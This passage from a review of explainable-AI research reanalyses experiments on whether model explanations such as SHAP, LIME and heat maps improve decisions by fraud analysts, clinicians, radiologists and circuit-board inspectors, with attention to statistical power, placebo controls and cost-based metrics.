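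Screening out explanations that fail forward simulation is reasonable when they are supposed to help people by improving their understanding of the model. But a display of similar past payments might help an analyst recognise fraud without helping them predict the model's output, so forward simulation could wrongly eliminate it. A small experiment can also miss a real improvement, as Hase and Bansal's wide margins of error show.

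Some jobs require predicting what a model will do. Someone checking a model before release, for example, needs to anticipate which inputs it will get wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this themselves when they used the model's weights to design the three-bathroom apartment. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) treats prediction as one of several facets of usefulness, which each need their own test. Others include learning that lasts after the explanation is gone and knowing when to distrust the model on unfamiliar inputs.

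Researchers still use simulation as a general measure of usefulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does so explicitly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) justifies it by citing an established correlation between simulation scores and people's judgments of an explanation's usefulness. Even if that correlation is reliable, those judgments don't measure how well people make decisions. The second paper also replaces the human participants with a model, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanation.

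### Whether faithfulness scores do better

Baer and colleagues tested whether more faithful explanations help people predict what an AI will do. They showed 200 participants line charts that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map meant to highlight that stretch covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it, depending on the participant's group.

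| Overlap with the correct stretch | Correct predictions of the AI |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 62% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 52% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. A better faithfulness score may therefore help only in some ranges. Even with a perfect heat map, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly.

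Ratings again predicted accuracy poorly. In the two conditions with the least faithful heat maps, where accuracy was close to chance, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Ratings correlated consistently with accuracy only when the heat map was fully correct.

The outcome in this experiment was still forward simulation, whereas *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) used decisions about risk. The study compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in a feature treated as missing, over 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Two standard tests of faithfulness remove the most important features or put them back, and measure how the model's certainty changes. The versions that scored best on these tests were both among the three that participants found most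 confusing.

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, although several made participants more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are disconnected from usefulness for decisions. Their analysis supports a narrower conclusion, because they tested only whether the scores predicted clarity and confidence, and did not test accuracy in the same way.

Baer and colleagues describe an earlier image-classification experiment by Nguyen and colleagues that did compare such scores with how well people and AI performed together. It found no relationship, but participants could often recognise the images without a good explanation, so a better one could add little.

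The recent work therefore extends the doubts about proxy tasks to faithfulness scores, but it does not show that either measure is always uninformative. A stronger test would compare several explanations that affect the same decisions differently and check whether proxy tasks or faithfulness scores rank them correctly. The eight versions of Shapley values could not provide this test, because none had a detectable effect on accuracy.

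## Fraud analysts reviewing card payments

The merchant in the running example took part in two experiments that tested whether explanations help professional fraud analysts. In the 2021 experiment, by Jesus and colleagues, analysts made more correct decisions with an explanation than with the score alone, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with the same three analysts, under conditions closer to their job. Explanations slowed the analysts down and did not detectably improve their decisions.

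### The 2021 experiment

Jesus and colleagues took 1,300 payments from the merchant's records for November 2019. All had model scores in the range sent to human review, where the model is least certain, and half were meant to be fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 200 payments using only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score added, then 900 with both the score and an explanation. Each of three methods supplied the explanations for 300 of those 900.

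The three methods were LIME, the tree-based version of SHAP, and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a payment down each decision tree in the forest and credits each change in the predicted score to the feature tested at that branch. All three methods produce feature attributions, and the analysts saw them in the same format so that appearance would not affect the comparison. A panel named, in plain words, the six features with the largest contributions, with red for those that raised the fraud score and green for those that lowered it.

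| Information shown | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

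The score made the analysts a quarter faster but 11 points less accurate. Jesus and colleagues count the loss of accuracy as significant (p = 0.08) because they had set their threshold at 10% instead of the usual 5%. They suggest that the score may mislead analysts about payments in this band because the model's predictions for them are uncertain.

Adding an explanation to the score raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 points, depending on the method, but this incremental effect was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later mistakenly described it as a significant increase. Jesus and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of seven or eight, and their 2021 result doesn't show that explanations were useless.

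Part of the gain probably came from differences in the share of fraudulent payments between conditions. The reported rates imply that fraud made up about 46% of the payments in the data-only condition and 53% in the score-only condition. The analysts approved most payments whatever they were shown, so a condition with more fraud would produce more errors. If half the payments in every condition were fraudulent, the gain from explanations would shrink to between 3.7 and 6.8 points.

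After each explained payment, the analysts rated the explanation. They thought LIME did less than the other two methods to speed up their decisions, and they were slowest with it. Jesus and colleagues suspect that LIME's explanations were too repetitive. The model had 111 features, but only 34 appeared in LIME's top six, and one of them appeared for 90% of the payments. TreeInterpreter's explanations drew on 107 features. For the same payment, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared on average less than a quarter of their listed features, so the reasons an analyst saw depended heavily on which method the researchers used.

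### Four requirements for a realistic test

Amarasinghe and colleagues judge experiments against four requirements, which several of them had set out in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020):

- **A real task.** Participants make the decision they would make at work, and the researchers measure success by what the organisation wants from that decision.
- **Real data.** The cases come from the place where the model will be used, with their usual mix and messiness.
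- **Real users.** The participants are people with the expertise to do the job.
- **Sound inference.** The experiment includes the comparison that isolates the explanation, enough cases to detect an effect, and an analysis that allows for uncertainty.

The 2021 experiment had real users and the right comparison, but its sample, task and performance measure did not reflect the analysts' job. Half the payments in the sample were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those that normally reach the merchant's analysts. The analysts also had to approve or reject every payment, although at work they can pass a doubtful one to a senior colleague. The experiment measured accuracy, which gives a $20 mistake the same weight as a $2,000 one, and a blocked legitimate sale the same weight as a successful fraud.

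| Requirement | 2021 experiment | 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Real task | Approve or reject, judged by accuracy | Approve, reject or escalate, judged by money lost and time |
| Real data | Merchant's payments, about 50% fraud | Merchant's payments, about 15% fraud |
| Real users | Three professional analysts | The same three analysts |
| Sound inference | 200 or 300 payments per condition | 500 payments per condition, with two placebo conditions |

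The 2022 experiment repeated the five conditions of 2021 and added two in which analysts saw placebo explanations in the usual panel. One placebo listed features picked at random. The other listed features that could have no bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the time stamp or the last two digits of the buyer's IP address. If analysts decided better with SHAP than with the score alone, but equally well with the irrelevant features, the benefit would have come from having a panel to look at, not from the information SHAP gave about the model.

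### Percent Dollar Regret

To measure the money at stake, Amarasinghe and colleagues devised Percent Dollar Regret. It is the value that the merchant loses through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what it would have earned if every decision had been right:

PDR = [ Σ(blocked legitimate payments) (β + δλ)·v + Σ(approved frauds) α·v ] ÷ Σ(all legitimate payments) (1 + λ)·v

Here v is the value of a payment in dollars. A legitimate customer is worth the present sale plus future purchases, whose expected value is λ times that sale. Blocking a legitimate payment loses the sale with probability β, which can be below 1 because the customer may try another card. The probability that the merchant loses the customer for good is δ.

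The last parameter, α, is the cost of approving a fraudulent payment. The merchant repays the cardholder, loses the goods and pays a surcharge. Lax checks may also attract more fraud or bring penalties from the card processors.

The researchers set β at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and λ at 3, based on the data and conversations with the analysts. Blocking a legitimate payment therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value, and approving it earns four times its value. Their conclusions were stable when they varied these parameters.

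The paper gives α as −3, but the printed formula adds up losses, so α should be +3. With −3, each fraud an analyst approved would lower the regret, as if the merchant had profited from it. A weight of −3 would make sense if the formula added up revenue.

The error seems to affect only the notation. If every payment had the same value, the error rates reported for analysts with the score alone would give a regret of 9.1% with +3 and −4.3% with −3. The paper reports 8.9%, which is close to the result with +3.

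A small example shows how regret differs from accuracy. If an analyst reviews ten $100 payments and eight are legitimate, perfect decisions would be worth 8 × 4 × $100 = $3,200.

| Two mistakes | Accuracy | Loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two legitimate payments blocked | 80% | $80 + $80 = $160 | 5.0% |
| One legitimate payment blocked, one fraud approved | 80% | $80 + $300 = $380 | 11.9% |
| Two frauds approved | 80% | $300 + $300 = $600 | 18.8% |

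At these costs, approving a fraudulent payment is almost four times as bad as blocking a legitimate one of the same size. An analyst who wants to minimise regret should block any payment with more than about a 21% chance of being fraudulent.

Judging analysts by accuracy instead of regret would favour quite different behaviour. With 15% of payments fraudulent, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition of the 2022 experiment. But if all payments had the same value, that analyst's regret would be about 13%, worse than in any of those conditions.

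The regret calculation assumes that the senior analyst always decides escalated payments correctly, so an analyst could reduce regret to zero by escalating everything. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes to the decision time for each escalation to account for the extra work, so regret has to be read together with decision time.

### What happened in 2022

| Information shown | Regret | Time per payment | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
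|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

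The score saved analysts 28 seconds per payment, cut escalations by more than half and raised accuracy by almost six points. But regret hardly changed, because analysts blocked fewer legitimate payments without catching more fraud, and missing fraud costs more than blocking a legitimate payment.

Amarasinghe and colleagues found that adding an explanation from any of the three methods to the score made no further significant difference to regret, accuracy or escalations. But the analysts took 16 seconds longer per payment with TreeSHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). With LIME, they had the highest accuracy in the experiment but also the highest regret, so a merchant that chose a method by the analysts' accuracy would have chosen the one with which it lost the most money.

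The times include ten minutes for each escalation, so they partly reflect how often the analysts asked for help. Excluding those ten minutes, the analysts spent about 38 seconds per payment when they saw only the score, and between 42 and 53 seconds in the five conditions with a panel, real or placebo. Most of the slowdown therefore seems to come from reading six more lines, whatever they contain.

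### More confidence, same decisions

The analysts also rated their confidence in each decision and the information they had. In 2021 they had answered questions only after payments shown with an explanation, but Amarasinghe and colleagues asked the same questions in every condition, which let them compare the ratings with those for the score alone.

With only the data, the analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions. This rose to 24% when they also had the score, and by more than ten further percentage points with the real explanations. They also rated the information more highly when they had an explanation, but the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the merchant had asked its analysts whether to keep the explanations, they would probably have said yes.

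The placebo explanations did not have this effect. The analysts were about as confident with them as with the score alone, and they rated the information worse than in the data-only condition, even though they saw the same data plus the score. They could evidently tell a plausible reason from a useless one. So the content of the real explanations affected how the analysts felt, even though their decisions were no better than with the placebos.

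Ratings generally rose as the experiment went on, and the analysts saw the explanations after the score, so some of the added confidence may have come from practice. Practice can't account for the placebos' low ratings, because the analysts saw those last.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of the 2021 study to their more realistic design. Part of this claim can be checked by recalculating the 2021 results for a fraud rate of 15%, keeping the rates at which analysts caught fraud and blocked legitimate payments the same. The regret figures below also assume that all payments have the same value.

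| Information shown in 2021 | Accuracy, as reported | Accuracy with 15% fraud | Regret with 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |

Jesus and colleagues concluded that analysts decide most accurately from the data alone, but this result depends on the fraud rate. If 15% of payments were fraudulent and analysts behaved the same way, they would be more accurate with any of the three explanations than with the data alone. The explanations led analysts to block fewer legitimate payments, which improves accuracy more when most payments are legitimate.

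However, the explanations still do better than the score alone on both measures, so a realistic fraud rate and a measure based on money do not by themselves eliminate the 2021 gain. The larger change was in the analysts' performance with the score alone. In 2021 they caught 25% of the fraud and blocked 20% of the legitimate payments. In 2022 they caught 49% and blocked 12%, which left much less for explanations to improve.

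There are several possible reasons, which the two experiments can't separate because the researchers changed many things at once. In 2022 the analysts could escalate the hardest cases instead of guessing, and they may have judged better because the mix of payments resembled their normal work. They had also been through a similar test before. Or they may have done worse by chance in 2021, when the score-only condition contained just 200 payments.

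### How much the 2022 result rules out

A non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small. Each condition had 500 payments, more than in 2021, but at a 15% fraud rate only about 75 of them were fraudulent, and missed fraud accounts for most of the regret.

Regret was 0.8 points higher with TreeSHAP than with the score alone. The margin of error on this difference would be about 2.3 points if all payments had the same value, and a few expensive frauds would make it wider. TreeSHAP could therefore have reduced regret by 1.5 points without the experiment detecting it. That is about a sixth of what the merchant was losing with the score alone, and would probably justify some extra time for analysts to read the explanations.

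The explanations may also have done harm. With real explanations, the analysts caught about 39% of the fraud, down from 49% with the score alone. With so few frauds, the drop could be due to chance, but a merchant would want to know about it before installing the panel. Amarasinghe and colleagues say in their abstract that they found no evidence that the methods were useful, which is fair. Elsewhere they call the methods ineffective, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

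The evidence that explanations slowed the analysts is better. The slowdown remained in a regression that controlled for payment value and differences between analysts. But the researchers made many comparisons, so p-values of 0.01 and 0.03 are not overwhelming evidence.

The study also had only three participants. The researchers assigned payments to conditions at random, so they could fairly compare how these three people decided, but the results can't show how another analyst would respond to the same panel. Adding more payments wouldn't fix this. The limitation is serious for a company with less experienced staff, but less so for this merchant, because these three were all the analysts available for the work.

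Another weakness is that all three analysts saw the data alone first, then the score, and then the explanations. They approved 72% of payments in the first stage, 81% in the second and about 86% in the two placebo conditions at the end. The information on the screen may have caused this rise, but so may anything else that changed over time, such as the analysts growing more lenient.

Novelty might explain why the analysts slowed down when explanations were added. Practice can't, because it normally makes people faster. TreeSHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the one they took longest over. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that by the time the placebos appeared, the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful panels. The extra 16 seconds could shrink after a few weeks of use. Shuffling the conditions, so that each analyst reviewed payments with and without explanations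 throughout the experiment, would have removed most of these order effects without recruiting more analysts.

The experiment also gave the analysts no feedback on their decisions. They told the researchers that in their job they learn over time whether they were right. An explanation might become more useful once an analyst has seen which of the model's reasons tend to indicate real fraud. To test this, Amarasinghe and colleagues propose giving analysts a training period and a performance review in each condition, and measuring only the decisions they make afterward.

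### Other experiments on alerts and fraud

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked a similar question before either of these experiments. Participants judged whether a classifier's alerts were correct, sometimes with a SHAP explanation and sometimes without. They did not perform significantly differently with the explanations. Recordings of their reflections suggest that they considered the explanations, but that the model's confidence score was still one of their main sources of evidence.

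The pattern at the merchant is unlikely to be limited to the three people tested there, because it also appeared among 37 people in the previous section's experiment on eight versions of Shapley values. But both experiments tested only feature attributions.

Feature attributions may not help a fraud analyst much because they mostly repeat what is already on the screen. For the headphones payment, the analyst can already see that the addresses differ. Learning that the mismatch added 130 points to the score does not help the analyst judge whether the headphones are a gift or a thief's purchase.

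When Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the analysts afterwards, the analysts asked for two improvements. They wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions. For the headphones, that might mean showing how analysts had handled earlier payments with mismatched addresses. They also wanted the explanations used to rearrange the screen, so that the relevant details were easy to find and the panel saved them time instead of giving them more to read.

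## Clinicians and factory inspectors

The merchant's two experiments relied on the same three analysts. Other researchers have tested much larger groups of professionals, comparing their performance when given a prediction alone with their performance when also given an explanation. In most of the medical experiments, the explanation added less than three percentage points of accuracy, often with no clear evidence of a gain. But radiologists looking for lung lesions gained almost five points, and factory workers checking circuit boards gained almost eight.

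### Anaesthetists forecasting low blood oxygen

Lundberg, Nair and colleagues reported an early and optimistic medical result in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017; journal version 2018). They built Prescience, a system that forecasts hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood. The result came from the experiment with five anaesthetists mentioned earlier, which had no group that saw only the prediction.

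Prescience compares a patient's risk with the usual risk and shows how much each of the patient's features contributes to the difference. In one example, a normal pulse multiplies the odds of hypoxaemia by 0.75, shallow breaths by 1.4, a high body-mass index by 1.9 and everything else by 1.2. The patient's odds are therefore 0.75 × 1.4 × 1.9 × 1.2, or about 2.4, times the usual level.

The anaesthetists estimated the risk of hypoxaemia from recordings of past operations, with help from Prescience on about half of the cases. They made 198 forecasts for whole operations and 523 for the next five minutes of an operation in progress. Lundberg and colleagues scored them by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a random case that led to hypoxaemia than to a random one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5.

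| Forecast | Anaesthetists alone | With Prescience and its explanations | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Both improvements are statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but Lundberg and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They calculated the p-values by resampling the cases, so the p-values don't account for the chance that five other anaesthetists would have responded differently.

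The last column of the table shows how much the missing group matters. An anaesthetist who ignored the reasons and copied the risk would have beaten the assisted group's average on both tasks. When the anaesthetists moved away from the system's forecast, their own forecasts were more likely to be worse than better. The results fit two possibilities: the explanations may have persuaded the anaesthetists to trust a good forecast, or encouraged them to second-guess it.

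The experiment also measured only forecasts, though these explanations are most promising as a guide to treatment. An anaesthetist can increase the size of a patient's breaths but can't change the patient's weight during surgery. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that 20% of the predicted risk depends on drugs and settings the anaesthetist controls. A list of reasons might help an anaesthetist choose which setting to adjust even if it didn't improve their forecasts.

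In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) find that SHAP has since become the dominant explanation method for prediction models in anaesthesia, and that the models remain largely unused at the bedside.

### Respiratory failure with accurate and biased advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan did include a group that saw the prediction without an explanation, in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then made three assessments for each patient (MDedge), judging how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

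All participants first assessed two patients without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). For the next six patients, 231 participants saw only model predictions, and 226 also saw image-based explanations. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased.

| Information shown | Change from baseline, in points | 95% confidence interval |
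|---|---|---|
| Standard prediction | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard prediction and explanation | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased prediction and explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the standard model, adding the explanation to the prediction increased the gain by 1.5 points. If the two gains were independent estimates, the margin of error on this difference would be about 3.4 points, so the data fit anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of nearly five.

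The biased model matters more for policy, because regulatory guidance had called for explanations to limit the damage from a model's errors. Explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11 points that clinicians lost by using the biased model, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. That is a little strong, since the top of the interval would be a recovery of almost two-thirds of the loss. But even with that recovery, clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no model, so explanations like these are a poor substitute for finding the bias before the model reaches a hospital.

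In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlighted area of an X-ray shows a doctor where the model found its evidence, but the doctor still has to work out what the model inferred from that area and whether the area was relevant.

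### Melanoma explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

An explanation that names the medical evidence should be easier to judge. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gives such explanations. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 magnified images of moles and melanomas, and the model learned from these annotations to look for the features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge or thick branched lines. The model diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two such features. Its explanation names them and outlines them on the image.

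Chanda and colleagues tested it with 116 clinicians, who diagnosed images first by themselves, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and explanation. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a person's accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles. Unlike ordinary accuracy, it doesn't reward someone for always giving the more common answer.

| Phase | Balanced accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
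|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66.2% | 63.8% to 68.7% |
| Diagnosis alone | 72.3% | 70.2% to 74.3% |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 71.0% to 75.3% |

The diagnosis raised accuracy by about six points. The explanation added 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −1 to 3 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. This is better evidence that the effect is small than the fraud experiments, because it comes from many more people.

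The explanations changed clinicians' confidence and trust much more than their decisions. Clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the model by about 18%, compared with seeing the model's diagnosis alone. They also agreed with the model more often, by 2.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.65 to 4.2). When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 68%, but this increase was not statistically significant. The explained phase also showed clinicians how certain the model was, which may account for some of these changes.

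*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, had doctors choose insulin doses unaided, then with the AI's dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. For ten cases, it also used a kind of placebo, made by shuffling the features and their contributions without telling the doctors. Few medical experiments have this valuable control. However, the score used to compare real and shuffled explanations combined the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence, so a real explanation could have scored higher just by making doctors surer of the same doses.

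### A second melanoma experiment finds a gain

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, repeated the comparison with an improved version of the model and 76 dermatologists, whose eye movements they tracked. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images while able to see the model's diagnoses, then diagnosed them again with explanations as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% (95% interval 77.0% to 82.6%) to 82.7% (80.3% to 85.0%), a statistically significant gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.013).

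This result is compatible with the 2024 one, because a true gain of one or two points would fit both experiments. The p-value implies an interval of roughly 0.6 to 5 points, which overlaps with the 2024 interval.

The explanations also may not have caused the gain. The dermatologists had already seen every image once before the explanations appeared, and people sometimes correct a mistake on a second look. Over 16 images, 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist, so occasional corrections would be enough to produce it. A group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown how much a second look helps.

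*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. As in the 2024 melanoma experiment, the prediction accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the further 0.8 points with the map were not statistically significant. The review rates only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) at low risk of bias, including this one.

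### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the larger gains. In its two preregistered experiments, each participant saw either a model's score alone or the same score with a heat map.

In the first, workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing or wrongly fitted component. A score from 0 to 100 showed how likely each board was to be faultless. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could be wrong. The heat map highlighted places where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one, and every worker had an image of a faultless board for comparison. The results cover 48 workers, all from one shift.

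In the second, 113 American radiologists decided whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. The score worked in the same way, and the heat map highlighted the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the score.

| Measure | Score alone | Score and heat map | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Factory workers: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
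| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiologists: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |

The heat map added 7.7 points to the factory workers' balanced accuracy and 4.7 to the radiologists'. Senoner and colleagues' standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 3 to 12 points for the factory workers and 1 to 8 points for the radiologists. Neither group became slower. The factory workers spent about five seconds on each board with or without the heat map, whereas the fraud analysts took longer when they had an explanation to read.

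The radiologists' improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. Those with and without heat maps found the same share of lesions, but the published rates imply that those with heat maps wrongly reported a lesion in about 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays, compared with 14 for those without. Fewer healthy patients would then need a CT scan to rule out a lesion.

### Most of the gain came from following good advice

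Senoner and colleagues expected heat maps to help people follow the model more often when it was right and overrule it more often when it was wrong. Both happened in the factory, but the radiologists improved only at following the model when it was right.

| Share of cases | Score alone | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: followed correct advice | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% |
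| Radiologists: followed correct advice | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: overruled wrong advice | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Radiologists with heat maps accepted about half of the model's mistakes, compared with 42% without them. Their overall accuracy still improved because the model was rarely wrong. Its scores imply only five mistakes in the 50 X-rays. The formula for accuracy from the section on proxy tasks then gives 0.9 × 72.4 + 0.1 × 57.7 = 71% correct decisions without the heat map and 0.9 × 82.1 + 0.1 × 50.8 = 79% with it. The radiologists gained from agreeing more with a model that was usually right, so an explanation that only made them more trusting would have had the same effect.

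The evidence that factory workers became better at catching the model's mistakes is also weaker than it looks from the percentages, because the model made so few mistakes. Judging by its scores, it was wrong about five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. The published percentages are consistent with 22 workers having no heat maps and 26 having them. The first group would then have accepted 15 of 110 wrong predictions, and the second group four of 130. The difference is clear, but it concerns the same five boards, and another model might make mistakes that are harder to spot.

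Workers with heat maps found about 26 of the 28 defects on average, compared with 23 for those without. The model had already flagged most of the extra defects. Workers with heat maps each corrected only about half a model mistake more, so better corrections can explain at most half a defect of the gain. The rest were boards with a low score that workers without heat maps had looked at and approved anyway.

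*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases where the advice was correct, and acknowledges that agreeing with wrong advice has different implications. This design can't show whether participants judged the advice better or just followed it more often, because anything that increases agreement also increases accuracy, including a panel of empty reassurance.

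### How weak the prediction-only group was

The table below compares the incremental effects. The neurosurgeon and respiratory failure results use ordinary accuracy and the others use balanced accuracy, so small differences between rows mean little. The intervals are approximate and are calculated from the published standard errors, p-values or confidence intervals.

| Professionals | Prediction alone | With explanation | Difference, in points | 95% interval |
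|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% | +1.5 | −2 to 5 |
| Clinicians, melanoma, 2024 | 72.3% | 73.2% | +0.9 | −1 to 3 |
| Dermatologists, melanoma, 2025 | 79.9% | 82.7% | +2.8 | 0.6 to 5 |
| Neurosurgeons, brain scans | 87.7% | 88.5% | +0.8 | Not significant |
| Radiologists, lung lesions | 79.1% | 83.8% | +4.7 | 1 to 8 |
| Factory workers, circuit boards | 88.6% | 96.3% | +7.7 | 3 to 12 |

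Some of the contrast may be due to chance, because the radiologists' interval overlaps with those of the other clinicians. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between the factory result and the first melanoma experiment, because the low end of the factory interval is about as high as the top of the melanoma interval.

The gain in the factory may have been large because workers without the heat map made poor use of the score. If they had rejected every board that scored below 90, their balanced accuracy would have been 95.6%, seven points higher than it was. Senoner and colleagues did not tell any group how accurate the model was, so a worker who saw a score of 84 and no obvious fault had little reason to believe the score. The heat map brought workers roughly to the model's level. Telling them that the model classified 195 of 200 boards correctly might have produced much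 of the same gain.

But room for improvement can't be the whole explanation. The melanoma model had a balanced accuracy of 81% on its test images, almost nine points above the clinicians who saw its diagnosis. They had at least as much to gain from following it as the factory workers did, but they gained only 0.9 points. The model's accuracy doesn't explain the pattern either. The lung-lesion and melanoma models were about equally accurate, at 82% and 81%, but the radiologists gained more.

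Senoner and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller in Jabbour's experiment because the biased predictions reduced the clinicians' trust in the AI. This is possible, but the clinicians can't have become very suspicious, because the biased predictions still lowered their accuracy by 9 to 11 points. Those without explanations saw the same biased predictions, so distrust would explain the small difference between the groups only if it made clinicians ignore explanations in particular.

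### Whether the user can check the highlighted place

Differences between the tasks fit the results better. A factory worker has a few seconds to find a small fault on a crowded board. If a component is missing, a good heat map highlights the gap, and the worker can confirm the fault by glancing at the reference image. Lung lesions are often small and easy to overlook, so a radiologist also benefits from knowing where to look. In both jobs, the person looks at the highlighted spot to see whether it contains a fault or lesion.

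Dermatologists don't have this search problem, because the image already shows the lesion. They have to decide what its features mean, and even experts often disagree about which features are present. When two clinicians in the 2024 experiment explained the same image, their lists of features had an average overlap of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between a clinician and the model was almost the same, at 0.27. Chanda and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reasons much like a dermatologist. But such low overlap also means that a clinician who disagrees with one of the model's features can't easily tell which of them is mistaken.

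There was a similar problem with the respiratory patients. A heat map can highlight a cloudy patch in the lung, but the clinician already knows that something is wrong and has to decide which disease caused it. The fraud analysts' feature attributions also mostly repeated what was already on the screen.

This account would also explain why expertise made little difference to how much the heat map helped in the factory task, since comparing a marked spot with a reference image takes no special knowledge. Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with people recruited online who had no experience of inspecting circuit boards. The heat map raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the factory workers. If it helped by letting experts compare the model's reasoning with their own knowledge, laypeople should have gained much less.

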